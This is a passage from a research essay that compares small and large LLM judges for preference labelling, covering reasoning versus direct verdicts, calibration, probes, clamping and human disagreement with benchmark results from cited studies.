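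This result is weaker evidence about judging than it seems, because the model knew from its instructions that the answer was probably harmful and only had to name the harm. A judge has to compare two answers that may both look acceptable. The 52B model's critiques were also often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. But a judge that makes an inaccurate criticism of the better answer may well choose the wrong one.

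### Three sizes of the same judge

Lee and colleagues ran a fuller test in 2023 with PaLM 2, a family of Google models. They gave the large version a basic prompt, which essentially asked which answer was better, and a detailed one, which resembled the instructions human raters get. They tried each prompt with and without reasoning and measured how often the judge agreed with people.

| Prompt | Summaries (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
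|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Basic, with reasoning | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |

Reasoning added 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 points with the basic prompt, but only 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with the detailed one. For summaries, the detailed instructions helped almost as much as reasoning did. Those instructions define coherence, accuracy and coverage, so perhaps reasoning helped mainly by leading the judge to generate such criteria itself.

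The judge's size mattered far more. On summaries, the extra-small version of PaLM 2 agreed with people 62.7 percent of the time, the small version 73.8 percent and the large version 78.0 percent. Lee and colleagues don't name the prompt for this comparison, but the large judge's score matches the one it got with the detailed prompt and reasoning, and they used that prompt to test all three sizes for position bias. All three judges therefore almost certainly reasoned, and the smallest still scored 15 points below the largest. Lee and colleagues give no direct-verdict score for the extra-small judge, so we can't tell how large the gap would have been without reasoning.

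Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain most of that gap, because the judge was given the full post and only had to compare two summaries. When Lee and colleagues tested for position bias by swapping the summaries, the extra-small judge picked the same position both times for 56 percent of pairs, compared with 21 percent for the small judge and 18 percent for the large one. If the averaged verdicts on those pairs were no better than coin flips, the extra-small judge was right on about 79 percent of the others and the large judge on about 84 percent. These are rough estimates, and the pairs a judge decides consistently are probably the easier ones. But they suggest that the extra-small judge often failed to compare the summaries at all, even after writing about them.

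Larger judges made mistakes in their reasoning too. In one example, a judge compared two summaries of a Reddit post about newly adopted kittens that had Giardia, a parasite. Only the first summary mentioned the diagnosis, but the judge credited it to the second and preferred that one for its better coverage. Lee and colleagues had sampled this reasoning with a lot of randomness. Averaging 16 sampled chains of reasoning lowered agreement from 78.0 percent to between 72.8 and 76.2 percent, depending on how random the sampling was, whereas Bai and colleagues had seen a small gain from averaging five. Lee and colleagues suspect that random sampling produces worse reasoning than always choosing the most likely next word.

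The weaker judge did surprisingly little harm to the finished policy. The baseline was a model trained on example Reddit summaries, before any reinforcement learning. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on the extra-small judge's labels over the baseline's in 68 percent of comparisons, versus 71 percent for the policy trained on the large judge's labels. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The extra-small judge's position errors may have partly averaged out, since the team presented every pair in both orders.

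### Judges that were trained to reason

An obvious objection is that PaLM 2 hardly reasoned. Lee and colleagues used versions trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning, and the rationales averaged 61 tokens. J1, Meta's trained judge, typically wrote about 500. A fairer test needs recent models of different sizes, each able to judge with long reasoning or with none.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides one, although its judges don't apply principles. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, from smallest to largest, judged AI agents working on a computer. For each step, the judge had to decide which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The table compares the judges' answers with human labels using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives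 rare and common labels equal weight.

| Judgment | Luna, no reasoning | Luna, maximum reasoning | Sol, no reasoning | Sol, maximum reasoning | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 90.4 | 97.7 | 94.5 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Subgoal feasible | 58.9 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Step makes progress | 53.6 | 52.8 | 69.5 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Subgoal completed | 81.2 | 93.3 | 67.8 | 94.3 | 97.6 |
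| Average | 71.0 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 82.0 | 95.4 |

On average, reasoning closes 124 percent of the gap between Luna's and Sol's direct verdicts. But that figure depends on Sol's oddly low score when it judges completed subgoals without reasoning. Across the other three judgments, reasoning closes only 23 percent of the gap. When both models reason, Sol's average lead grows from 3.8 to 6.3 points, much as in the simple model above.

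The differences between the four judgments are more informative. With maximum reasoning, Luna matches Sol at identifying which subgoal a step targets and nearly matches it at judging whether the subgoal is complete. Luna doesn't improve on feasibility, and it gets slightly worse on progress, where it ends nearly 17 points behind Sol's direct verdicts. Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective. For instance, a missing menu option may be hidden in a submenu, and a step that adds both a feature and a bug could count as progress or not. Still, the human reviewers scored above 90 on both, so people mostly agree on the answers and the judges are overlooking something.

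Reasoning also made Sol worse at judging feasibility. Human annotators marked 15.3 percent of cases infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7 percent infeasible without reasoning and only 5.1 percent with maximum reasoning. Perhaps a judge that reasons for longer finds more ways a subgoal might still be possible. One flaw in the comparison is that a feasibility verdict counts only if the judge first identified the right subgoal, so different settings are scored on slightly different steps.

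In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that the choice of model mattered more than the amount of reasoning. They had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers to very difficult exam questions. Switching between low and medium reasoning effort changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 points, and switching models changed it by 1.2. On the 47 answers where the judges disagreed most, switching reasoning effort changed accuracy by 0.3 points and switching models changed it by 12.7. However, every judge saw the correct answer, which left them little to work out, and the study didn't test the judges with reasoning turned off. No model was consistently best, so these differences aren't simply an effect of size.

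The evidence from mathematical proofs is more favorable to the hopeful view. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the reference grades 72 percent of the time at minimal reasoning effort and 84 percent at the highest. Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84 percent at its default setting and the same with about four times as much reasoning. The weaker judge apparently caught up by reasoning for longer, although the two models graded different samples, so the tie is only approximate, and a 120B model isn't small. A proof contains most of what a judge needs to check it, so in the simple model k is high and a has room to rise.

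### Putting the missing knowledge in the prompt

If small judges fall short because they lack knowledge, size should matter much less once the prompt supplies it. DeepSeek-GRM's large gain from a reference answer fits this prediction. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested the prediction on 16 open models with 0.6B to 14B parameters. Each judge saw a question, the correct answer and a student model's solution, and marked the solution right or wrong. Thirteen of the models did this both in at most 10 tokens and after reasoning for up to 8,192 tokens.

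Qwen3-4B scored 87.8 percent with reasoning and 87.6 percent without it, so reasoning explains little of why it came within 2 points of the best 14B judge. Putting the correct answer in the prompt had already removed most of the gap.

Very small judges struggled even when given the correct answer. Reasoning raised Llama-3.2-1B from 43.2 percent to 65.5 percent, the largest gain of any model. That closed about half of its gap to the 8B Llama model's direct verdicts, leaving it 21 points behind. The 0.6B Qwen3 judge also stayed well short of the larger Qwen3 judges. Judges this small seem to lack the skill to compare a solution with an answer key reliably, and reasoning only partly makes up for that.

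Written rules can serve the same purpose as a correct answer. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of why an automated system had denied someone's request. In one case, a family that applied for public housing had assets above the limit and already owned a home, either of which was enough for a denial. A model's explanation mentioned only the assets. This was true but useless, because the family would be turned down again even if it reduced its assets below the limit.

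Arunkumar gave three judges the rules, the case and an explanation, and had them rate from 1 to 5 whether acting on the explanation would work. The results are in AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. The judges returned only their ratings, and Arunkumar reports no reasoning before them, so these results don't show whether reasoning would close the gap. Gemma and Qwen are almost the same size, so the large difference between their scores shows that parameter count is only a rough guide to ability.

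A related experiment turned reasoning on for the models that wrote the explanations. Without reasoning (or with low-effort reasoning, for one model), four open models wrote explanations that gave the applicant a way to succeed in 40 to 77 percent of cases. With reasoning, they did so in 89 to 99 percent. For the weakest of the leading commercial models, the figure was 92 percent. So reasoning closed the gap between the open and commercial models when the rules were in the prompt, though the four open models' success rates fell to between 62 and 94 percent for requests with four or more independent grounds for denial.

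When Arunkumar took the rules away from Gemma-4-31B, its success rate fell from 97 to 58 percent, and from 100 to 15 percent on the public housing cases. The model wasn't reasoning in this test, and reasoning might have recovered some of the loss. Even so, a capable model evidently depended heavily on being given the rules.

A judge without the relevant knowledge is also easier to mislead. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had judges check answers to factual questions, with and without the reasoning that led to each answer. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, and only 23 percent were correct. As the judge, Qwen3-8B approved 58 percent of them when it saw only the answers and 88 percent when it also saw the reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 58.2 to 33.2 percent, while GPT-4o's stayed at 74.0 percent. A 70B Llama judge also lost accuracy, so size alone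 did not protect against the effect. The judges in this study read reasoning they were given and did not write their own. But a small judge that reaches a false claim through its own reasoning is in much the same position, because it has little other knowledge to check the claim against.

A better base model may help a small judge more than extra training in judging. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026), which tests judges on images as well as text, found that judging accuracy correlated strongly with general understanding. Recent general-purpose 4B and 8B models did better than several 7B models trained specifically as judges.

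A public principle is harder to supplement than a housing regulation. The regulation bars admission when assets exceed $100,000, but principle 23 doesn't define what counts as a side. Someone could add a definition to the prompt, but they would first have to settle what the public meant. The alternative is to train the small judge on a stronger judge's verdicts.

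## The case for using the judge's probabilities without reasoning

A small judge can learn which answer to prefer from a stronger judge's verdicts, but a verdict alone doesn't show how close the decision was. When a judge gives its verdict without reasoning first, its probabilities for A and B keep that information. The argument against reasoning is that losing this measure of uncertainty hurts a small judge more than reasoning helps it.

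Suppose a small judge is torn about a pair. If it reasoned about the pair many times, 60 percent of its chains of reasoning would argue for A and end with a probability of 0.98 for A. The other 40 percent would argue for B and end with 0.02 for A. Its overall probability for A is then

0.6 · 0.98 + 0.4 · 0.02 ≈ 0.60

The judge normally writes only one chain of reasoning, so the label is either 0.98 or 0.02 and doesn't show that another attempt might have reached the opposite verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) call this effect sharpening in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*.

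Sharpening does limited harm if the judge samples its reasoning chains at random. Out of 100 similar pairs where the judge leans 60–40 toward A, about 60 labels would favor A and 40 would favor B. The labels would be noisier, but a preference model trained on all of them would still end up near 0.6. Many setups, including the one Lee and colleagues used, instead have the judge always write the most likely next word. All 100 labels might then favor A at 0.98, and the policy would be trained as if a 60–40 judgment were nearly certain.

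Rounding a direct verdict to a hard label does the same damage, which may partly explain why soft labels worked so much better for Bai and colleagues. They guess that the soft labels worked better because they were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 70 percent were right about 70 percent of the time. Their 52B judge's direct probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on the test comparisons they had written.

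### Clamping the probabilities

Overconfident labels affect the policy through the score gap, log(p/(1 − p)). During reinforcement learning, a penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting point. If the penalty and the reward have equal weight, the ideal policy multiplies its original odds of writing A instead of B by p/(1 − p), which is e raised to the score gap.

| Label for A | Score gap | Odds of A over B multiplied by |
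|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

In practice the penalty is usually much lighter. Lee and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.05 and the reward a weight of 0.95, which makes the ideal policy's shift far larger in every row except the last.

When Bai and colleagues used the probabilities from reasoned verdicts unchanged, the policy learned to write more extreme responses. They then clamped the probabilities, replacing any outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. Clamping to between 20 and 80 percent improved results slightly, and clamping to between 40 and 60 percent improved them further, so they used the narrower range for their main results. They describe these improvements as qualitative and give no scores for them.

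Clamping limits the damage from a bad chain of reasoning. For a mistaken verdict of 0.98, it cuts the gap from 3.9 to 0.41. It shrinks the gaps for correct verdicts just as much, so it doesn't make the labels more accurate. It mainly stops the preference model from learning huge gaps wherever the judge is consistent, whether or not it is right.

The drawback is that almost every reasoned label becomes exactly 0.4 or 0.6. Advice that could give a baby botulism gets the same 0.4 as an answer with a slightly worse tone. Like hard labels, these show only which answer the judge preferred, so the preference model can only learn which cases are clear from how consistently the judge decides similar pairs.

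Even so, reasoning with clamping was about as good as no reasoning for a 52B judge in 2022, though it took more work. The policy trained on the clamped labels was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the policy trained on soft labels from direct verdicts.

### Scoring answers with and without reasoning

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much sharpening reduces accuracy. They tested GPT-4o and three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each judge either gave its verdict immediately or wrote a short explanation first. In one format, the judge scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9. The team then compared the two answers either by their most likely scores or by their mean scores, weighting each possible score by its probability.

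The mean score can show a slight preference that the most likely score does not. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 60 percent chance of an 8 and a 40 percent chance of a 9, and gives answer B a 60 percent chance of an 8 and a 40 percent chance of a 7. The most likely score is 8 for both, so they tie, but the mean is 8.4 for A and 7.6 for B.

In another format, the judge saw both answers and chose one, as in Constitutional AI. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, computed from the judges' full probabilities in both formats.

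| Judge | Scoring separately, with reasoning | Scoring separately, without | Choosing one, with reasoning | Choosing one, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |

When Wang and colleagues had their four judges score answers separately, all four did better without reasoning, and the small ones gained the most from skipping it. Reasoning widened Llama-3.1-8B's gap to GPT-4o's direct scores by 76 percent. The team also had the judges score both answers in one prompt. Across the two formats, the judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases when the team used the mean.

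Reasoning lowers accuracy largely because it makes the judge express less doubt in its probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of Llama's scores averaged 0.060 with reasoning and 0.101 without. When two answers had the same most likely score, choosing the one with the higher mean score was right 60 percent of the time with reasoning and 69 percent without. Dropping the reasoning raised Llama's accuracy by 6.6 points when the team used the mean score, but by only 2.6 points when it used the most likely score.

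Sharpening may be only part of the reason. Llama's largest gain from dropping the explanation, from 70.2 to 81.9 percent, came on mathematics and code, where reasoning should help most. Perhaps a short explanation commits the judge to a verdict before it can check anything. The team tried only one reasoning prompt per format and didn't train the judges to reason at length, so the results are weak evidence about trained reasoning judges like J1.

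The small judges did much worse without reasoning when they had to choose between two answers. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with human verdicts, Prometheus's accuracy fell from 75.4 percent with reasoning to 33.4 percent without it, well below chance. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two answers requires a more powerful judge, so reasoning helps a small judge more than it hurts by removing the doubt in its probabilities.

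That exception covers the standard Constitutional AI setup, so deleting only the reasoning step would probably make a small judge worse. Scoring answers separately as well looks more promising, since all three small judges got their best RewardBench results that way without reasoning. On MT-Bench, Prometheus reached 81.6 percent with this approach, compared with 75.4 percent with reasoning.

### Effects on the trained policy

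Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of these judgments, but Lee and colleagues trained one on similar judgments from their extra-small judge. The judge rated each summary from 1 to 10 without reasoning, and the policy's reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. People preferred this policy's summaries 60 percent of the time over those from a policy trained on comparisons the same judge made after reasoning, or 56 percent of the time after a correction for length.

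This is some of the most direct evidence that a small judge can do better without reasoning, but the two setups also differed in other ways. The reasoned comparisons were used to train a preference model on the early policy's answers, so that model could become outdated as the policy changed. The ratings without reasoning always applied to the policy's latest answers.

Another of their experiments used the large judge's labels to train two preference models, one on direct verdicts under the basic prompt and the other on reasoned verdicts under the detailed prompt. The reasoned labels agreed with people slightly more often than the direct ones, but the model trained on reasoned labels agreed with people 74.2 percent of the time, versus 77.9 percent for the model trained on direct labels. One would expect this if direct labels pass on more information than their accuracy suggests.

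But people preferred the policy trained on the reasoned labels 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after correcting for length. A preference model's accuracy therefore appears to be an unreliable predictor of how good the resulting policy will be. The prompts also differed in how much instruction they gave, so the preference may not be due to reasoning.

### Averaging over several chains of reasoning

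Averaging the labels from several chains should restore some of the lost uncertainty. In the example of the torn judge, ten random chains would usually split about six to four, giving an average label near 0.6. But Bai and colleagues found that averaging five chains slightly raised accuracy, while Lee and colleagues found that averaging 16 lowered it.

The two results may be compatible. Lee and colleagues' baseline was a single chain generated without random sampling, so their test combined the benefit of averaging with the harm randomness seems to do to each chain. Using 4 chains instead of 16 changed accuracy by no more than 0.4 points. If Bai and colleagues sampled their single chain as randomly as their five, their test measured only the benefit of averaging. Their hand-written examples of good reasoning may also have kept their judge's random chains from getting much worse.

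The main attraction of averaging is better calibration, but both teams reported only its effect on accuracy. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured calibration directly in *Calibrating LLM Judges*. They had judges from 8B to 70B write ten reasoning chains per pair and took the share that agreed with the majority verdict as the judge's confidence. They also asked each judge to state its confidence. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy on the human choices in PPE Preference. The last column is for a probe, a method explained below.

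| Judge | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten chains | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 16.6 | 14.3 | 9.3 |
| J1 8B | 18.8 | 31.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 19.4 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 19.5 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Llama 70B | 12.1 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| J1 70B | 12.0 | 19.7 | 3.9 |

Agreement among chains works well for the Qwen judges and badly for J1 8B, which is right on about 60 percent of these pairs. A 31-point gap therefore suggests that around nine of its ten chains usually agreed. Averaging can't recover a judge's uncertainty when nearly every chain makes the same choice.

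### Rewarding a judge for honest doubt

The usual reward for training a reasoning judge encourages this kind of false agreement. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A, and each training label records one person's choice. A judge that always picks A matches the label and earns the reward 60 percent of the time. A judge that picks A in 60 percent of its chains earns it only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore favors a judge whose chains all give the same verdict, even when people disagree.

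The table shows this doesn't always happen. J1 training more than doubled the agreement gap for the 8B Llama judge, but barely changed it for Qwen and slightly reduced it for the 70B Llama judge. Small judges may be more vulnerable, although one 8B model is weak evidence for that.

A different reward can make honest doubt pay. Suppose the judge also states a confidence c that A is better, and training subtracts the squared difference between c and the outcome. If 60 percent of people prefer A, the average penalty is

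0.6 · (1 − c)² + 0.4 · c²

This is smallest when c is 0.6. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes RLCR, an existing method that adds a penalty of this kind for tasks with checkable answers.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues extended the idea to open-ended prompts. They had a 4B model answer each prompt and predict the scores that a much larger judge, GPT-5.4, would give the answer. With only a few examples in the prompt, the model's predictions were well above chance, though noisy and often overconfident. On WildBench, training on 160 different examples raised their match with the judge's scores from 0.50 to 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. So even a very small model can distinguish degrees of quality to some extent, and a little training can bring out more of that ability. But the model learned to predict another model's scores for its own answers, which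 may be easier than predicting how people would compare two answers under a principle.

Long reasoning can also bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy without any special reward. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same 32B models on factual and academic questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.2 points for a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B and 12.9 for the ordinary version, though the two were almost equally accurate.

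The improvement seems to come from the way these models consider alternatives, check their answers and backtrack. When Yoon and colleagues removed those steps, calibration got significantly worse. The models' confidence also becomes more accurate as the reasoning goes on. A judge that writes "B may be fairer here, but it gives half its space to a false claim" has at least recorded an argument for the other side, whereas a short explanation usually gives reasons for only one verdict.

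These results compare long, self-correcting reasoning with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which the ordinary models had to do before stating their confidence. They therefore don't show that reasoning beats direct probabilities. The questions had known answers, and the models were four times the size of an 8B judge. In Radharapu and colleagues' tests, J1 8B stated its confidence slightly less accurately than the untrained Llama 8B, so the benefit may not carry over to small judges.

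### Reading confidence from inside the judge

A judge's activations (the numbers inside the network) may still reflect uncertainty after its written reasoning has reached one answer. Radharapu and colleagues looked for that uncertainty with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the activations to predict whether the verdict is correct. The judge reasons as usual, states its uncertainty and gives a verdict. The probe then multiplies each activation at the last token by a learned weight and adds up the results. The team chose the weights to minimize the squared difference between the prediction and whether the verdict was right, and left the judge unchanged.

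For J1 8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.6 points with the probe, compared with 18.8 for stated confidence and 31.0 for agreement among chains. The probe also needed about a tenth of the computing that the ten chains did. In principle, a judge can therefore reason and still produce a useful soft label. If the judge chooses A and the probe gives that verdict a 65 percent chance of being right, the label is 0.65. Clamping would give every verdict for A 0.60, while a probe can give 0.55 to a close call and 0.95 to a clear one.

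The probe is less reliable on unfamiliar data. Radharapu and colleagues trained it on PPE and tested it on two other benchmarks. On the difficult JudgeBench, the gap for J1 8B was 13.5 points, about half the gap for stated confidence. On the easier RewardBench, the probe's gap was 19.0 points, compared with only 0.7 for stated confidence. The judge was right far more often there than the probe predicted. Labels from such an underconfident probe would make the policy learn more slowly from good verdicts, which is probably a smaller problem than learning quickly from bad ones.

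Training a probe also requires pairs with known correct verdicts. For a public principle, someone would first have to ask people to judge pairs under that principle, and those people might disagree.

### When people disagree about the principle

Most measures of calibration assume that each pair has a correct answer. But suppose 55 percent of the public think answer A is the "most acceptable" one and 45 percent choose B. A label of 0.55 corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. If the judge reasons its way to the majority view and gives A a probability of 0.98, the gap becomes 3.9, almost 20 times as large. An accuracy test would count that verdict as correct, but the policy would learn to treat a narrow majority as near unanimity.

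Training a judge to reason may make this worse. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested how well models predict the spread of people's labels. Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers significantly harmed these predictions when people disagreed strongly, and making the models reason for longer didn't help. This matters for public constitutions because strong disagreement is most likely on the principles that need the most interpretation.

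A judge's reasoning may still contain some information about how much people disagree. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), models judged how likely various conclusions were, and Google's Gemini 3 tended to reason at greater length on items where people were less certain (a correlation of 0.50). A developer could in theory soften the labels that took the most reasoning, but a correlation of that size leaves many exceptions, and a small judge may not show the same pattern.

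Direct probabilities aren't a good measure of how much people disagree either. Wang and colleagues compared the spread of each judge's probabilities with the spread of human opinions on the MT-Bench pairs that had several human verdicts. Without reasoning, the correlations for GPT-4o were between 0.24 and 0.27. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers separately, the correlation was 0.14 without reasoning and 0.21 with it. When Llama had to choose between answers, the correlation wasn't significant with or without reasoning. A small judge's uncertainty mostly reflects its own difficulty with a pair, which has little to do with whether people disagree about it.

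A more direct solution is to train the judge on the spread of human opinion. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, did this with a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model. Their training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the judge's probabilities q are from the shares p of people who chose each option:

KL = sum over the options of p · log(p/q)

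If people split 60–40, the divergence is 0.90 when the judge gives 98–2 but only 0.02 when it gives 70–30. Because a handful of people may not represent the wider public, the team also altered the human shares slightly during training, each time in the direction that made the judge's task hardest.

The table compares three versions of the Qwen judge with an untrained GPT-4o on MT-Bench. Accuracy is how often the judge's most likely verdict matched the most common human verdict.

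| Judge | KL divergence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 3.36 | 62.0 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on the most common label | 0.83 | 63.0 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on the spread of labels | 0.68 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 2.48 | 68.5 |

The small judge came much closer than GPT-4o to the spread of human opinion, but GPT-4o was still nearly 5 points more accurate. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the most common label. Training on the spread helped more on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where it lowered the divergence from 0.72 to 0.31. Each SNLI item has labels from five people, while some MT-Bench pairs have only one person's verdict and so no spread to learn.

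Chen and colleagues note that each explanation from such a judge accounts for only a single sampled verdict, not the full set of probabilities. If the judge puts 55 percent on A and 45 percent on B, then explains why A is better, the explanation leaves out the 45 percent on B.

The bigger obstacle is that most preference datasets have only one human label per pair. The rankings of answers that OpenAI collected from the public come closer to what this training needs than the votes behind Anthropic's public constitution, which were about principles.

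## Does reasoning help with nuanced principles or mainly with checkable answers?

A benchmark average can hide large differences between kinds of question. Reasoning might help a judge a lot when it compares two solutions to an equation, but hardly at all when it decides which of two replies is more respectful. The average would then show a moderate gain, and anyone planning to apply a public constitution would expect too much from reasoning.

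In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report results separately for each kind of question. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters, each with and without its thinking mode, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. Each judge read a prompt and two answers from RewardBench and picked the better answer, seeing each pair in both orders.

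RewardBench sorts its pairs into four categories. Chat covers ordinary requests. Chat Hard contains pairs in which the worse answer often looks better. Safety is mostly about when a chatbot should refuse. The Reasoning category consists of mathematics and code. The table shows the 1.7B judge's accuracy on its own, with thinking, and with a written rubric but no thinking. The last two columns show how much of the accuracy gap each method closed between the 1.7B judge and the 4B judge without thinking.

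| Category | 1.7B alone | 1.7B with thinking | 1.7B with rubric | 4B alone | Gap closed by thinking | Gap closed by rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.5 | 93.0 | 87.3 | 95.1 | 76% | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 46.6 | 60.1 | 49.7 | 60.1 | 100% | 23% |
| Safety | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.5 | 84.2 | under 1% | 102% |
| Mathematics and code | 65.8 | 86.9 | 63.4 | 77.1 | 187% | −21% |

On mathematics and code, the 1.7B judge with thinking scored almost 10 points higher than the 4B judge without it. On Safety, thinking raised the 1.7B judge's score by only a tenth of a point, or one or two verdicts out of about 1,500. The 4B judge also improved with thinking. When both judges used it, the 4B judge's lead shrank from 11 to 9 points on mathematics and code, but grew from 13 to 19 on Chat Hard and from 13 to 16 on Safety.

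Chat Hard is probably weaker evidence that reasoning helps with nuanced judgments than it looks. Jayarao and colleagues describe it as full of subtle trade-offs, but the rubrics they wrote for it suggest that the judging is more mechanical. In one group of pairs, the worse answer solves a similar task instead of the one the user set. In another, it is eloquent but wrong. A judge can catch many of these faults by rereading the request and comparing each answer with it. That would also explain why the 1.7B judge scored below 50 percent without thinking, since it probably picked the better-looking answer. The two moon-landing answers are different, because both respond to the question and the judge has to decide what balance means.

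The 4B judge's mistakes show the same pattern. Thinking corrected about 90 percent of its errors on mathematics and code, 57 percent on Chat Hard and 39 percent on Safety. On Safety, it changed a wrong verdict to a right one for 6.2 percent of the pairs and a right verdict to a wrong one for 2.7 percent. In a smaller test across 23 languages, thinking added 20 points on mathematics and code, 11 on Chat Hard and 4 on Safety.

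These figures probably compare a long chain of reasoning with a short explanation, not with a direct verdict. The team's compute estimates suggest that the judges wrote a fair amount of text even with thinking switched off.

### A rubric instead of reasoning

On Safety, the rubric helped more than thinking did. With the rubric, the 1.7B judge matched the 4B judge without a rubric, and the 4B judge rose from 84.2 to 95.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent when it used thinking instead. Jayarao and colleagues say this is because safety judgments depend on a specific policy. A judge that hasn't seen the policy has to guess how cautious the benchmark's makers wanted a chatbot to be, and it can't work that out by thinking for longer.

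However, the rubrics revealed much more about the right answer than a policy normally would. The team wrote a separate one for each of five groups of safety prompts. The rubric for dangerous requests states that refusing is correct, and the rubric for harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, states that the chatbot must respond. The response pairs for these prompts typically contained one refusal and one answer that complied, so the judge mostly had to identify which response was the refusal.

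Someone had therefore already decided whether each group of prompts deserved a refusal, which is the hard part of applying a safety principle. The rubric worked more like the reference answers that helped DeepSeek-GRM so much. To do the same for principle 23, someone would have to label every prompt as a settled or disputed question before the judge saw it.

Even with this much help, the 0.6B judge's accuracy on Safety fell from 47.8 to 44.0 percent, where guessing would give 50. Part of the drop came from formatting, because the share of replies without a readable verdict rose from 2.8 to 5.8 percent. Thinking left the judge at 48.1 percent. Only worked examples raised it clearly above chance, to 58.0 percent with seven labeled pairs in the prompt.

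The 1.7B judge also learned from examples, though less than from the rubric. Seven examples closed 65 percent of its gap on Safety. So a very small judge may get more from seeing how people decided cases than from reading a rule. That would be a reason to ask the public for verdicts on cases too, as OpenAI did when it had people rank answers.

Combining reasoning with a rubric might work better than either alone. Jayarao and colleagues report results for thinking with the plain prompt and for rubrics without thinking, but not for the two together. The nearest evidence comes from RewardAnything, the 8B judge trained on written principles, which lost 8 points when it had to apply them without reasoning. That suggests reasoning and rubrics can work together, at least when the principles are as clear as those in its benchmark.

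### Why mathematics and code gain the most

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found much the same pattern on a wider range of tests. They ran Qwen3 judges with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters on RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and JudgeBench. The gains from reasoning were largest in mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge questions, the gains were small, and reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. The team also trained a router that turns reasoning on only where it is likely to help.

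Reasoning raised the 1.7B judge's average score from 70.0 to 78.4 percent, closing 68 percent of the gap to the 8B judge, which scored 82.2 percent without reasoning. But that average depends heavily on the mix of questions. Mathematics and code make up 48 percent of the pairs in RewardBench, and a benchmark like that will overstate how well reasoning substitutes for size in a judge applying a constitution.

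Zhang, Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations, each with an example. First, reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something. One problem depended on how many times 7 divides the product of all the numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes an extra factor of 7, so the answer is 8. Without reasoning, the judge preferred an answer that missed the extra factor, because that answer's explanation was more detailed. With reasoning, the judge did the calculation and picked the correct answer.

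Second, reasoning adds nothing when the difference is obvious. One answer said that Mars is red because of iron oxide and the other said copper oxide. The judge chose correctly both with and without reasoning.

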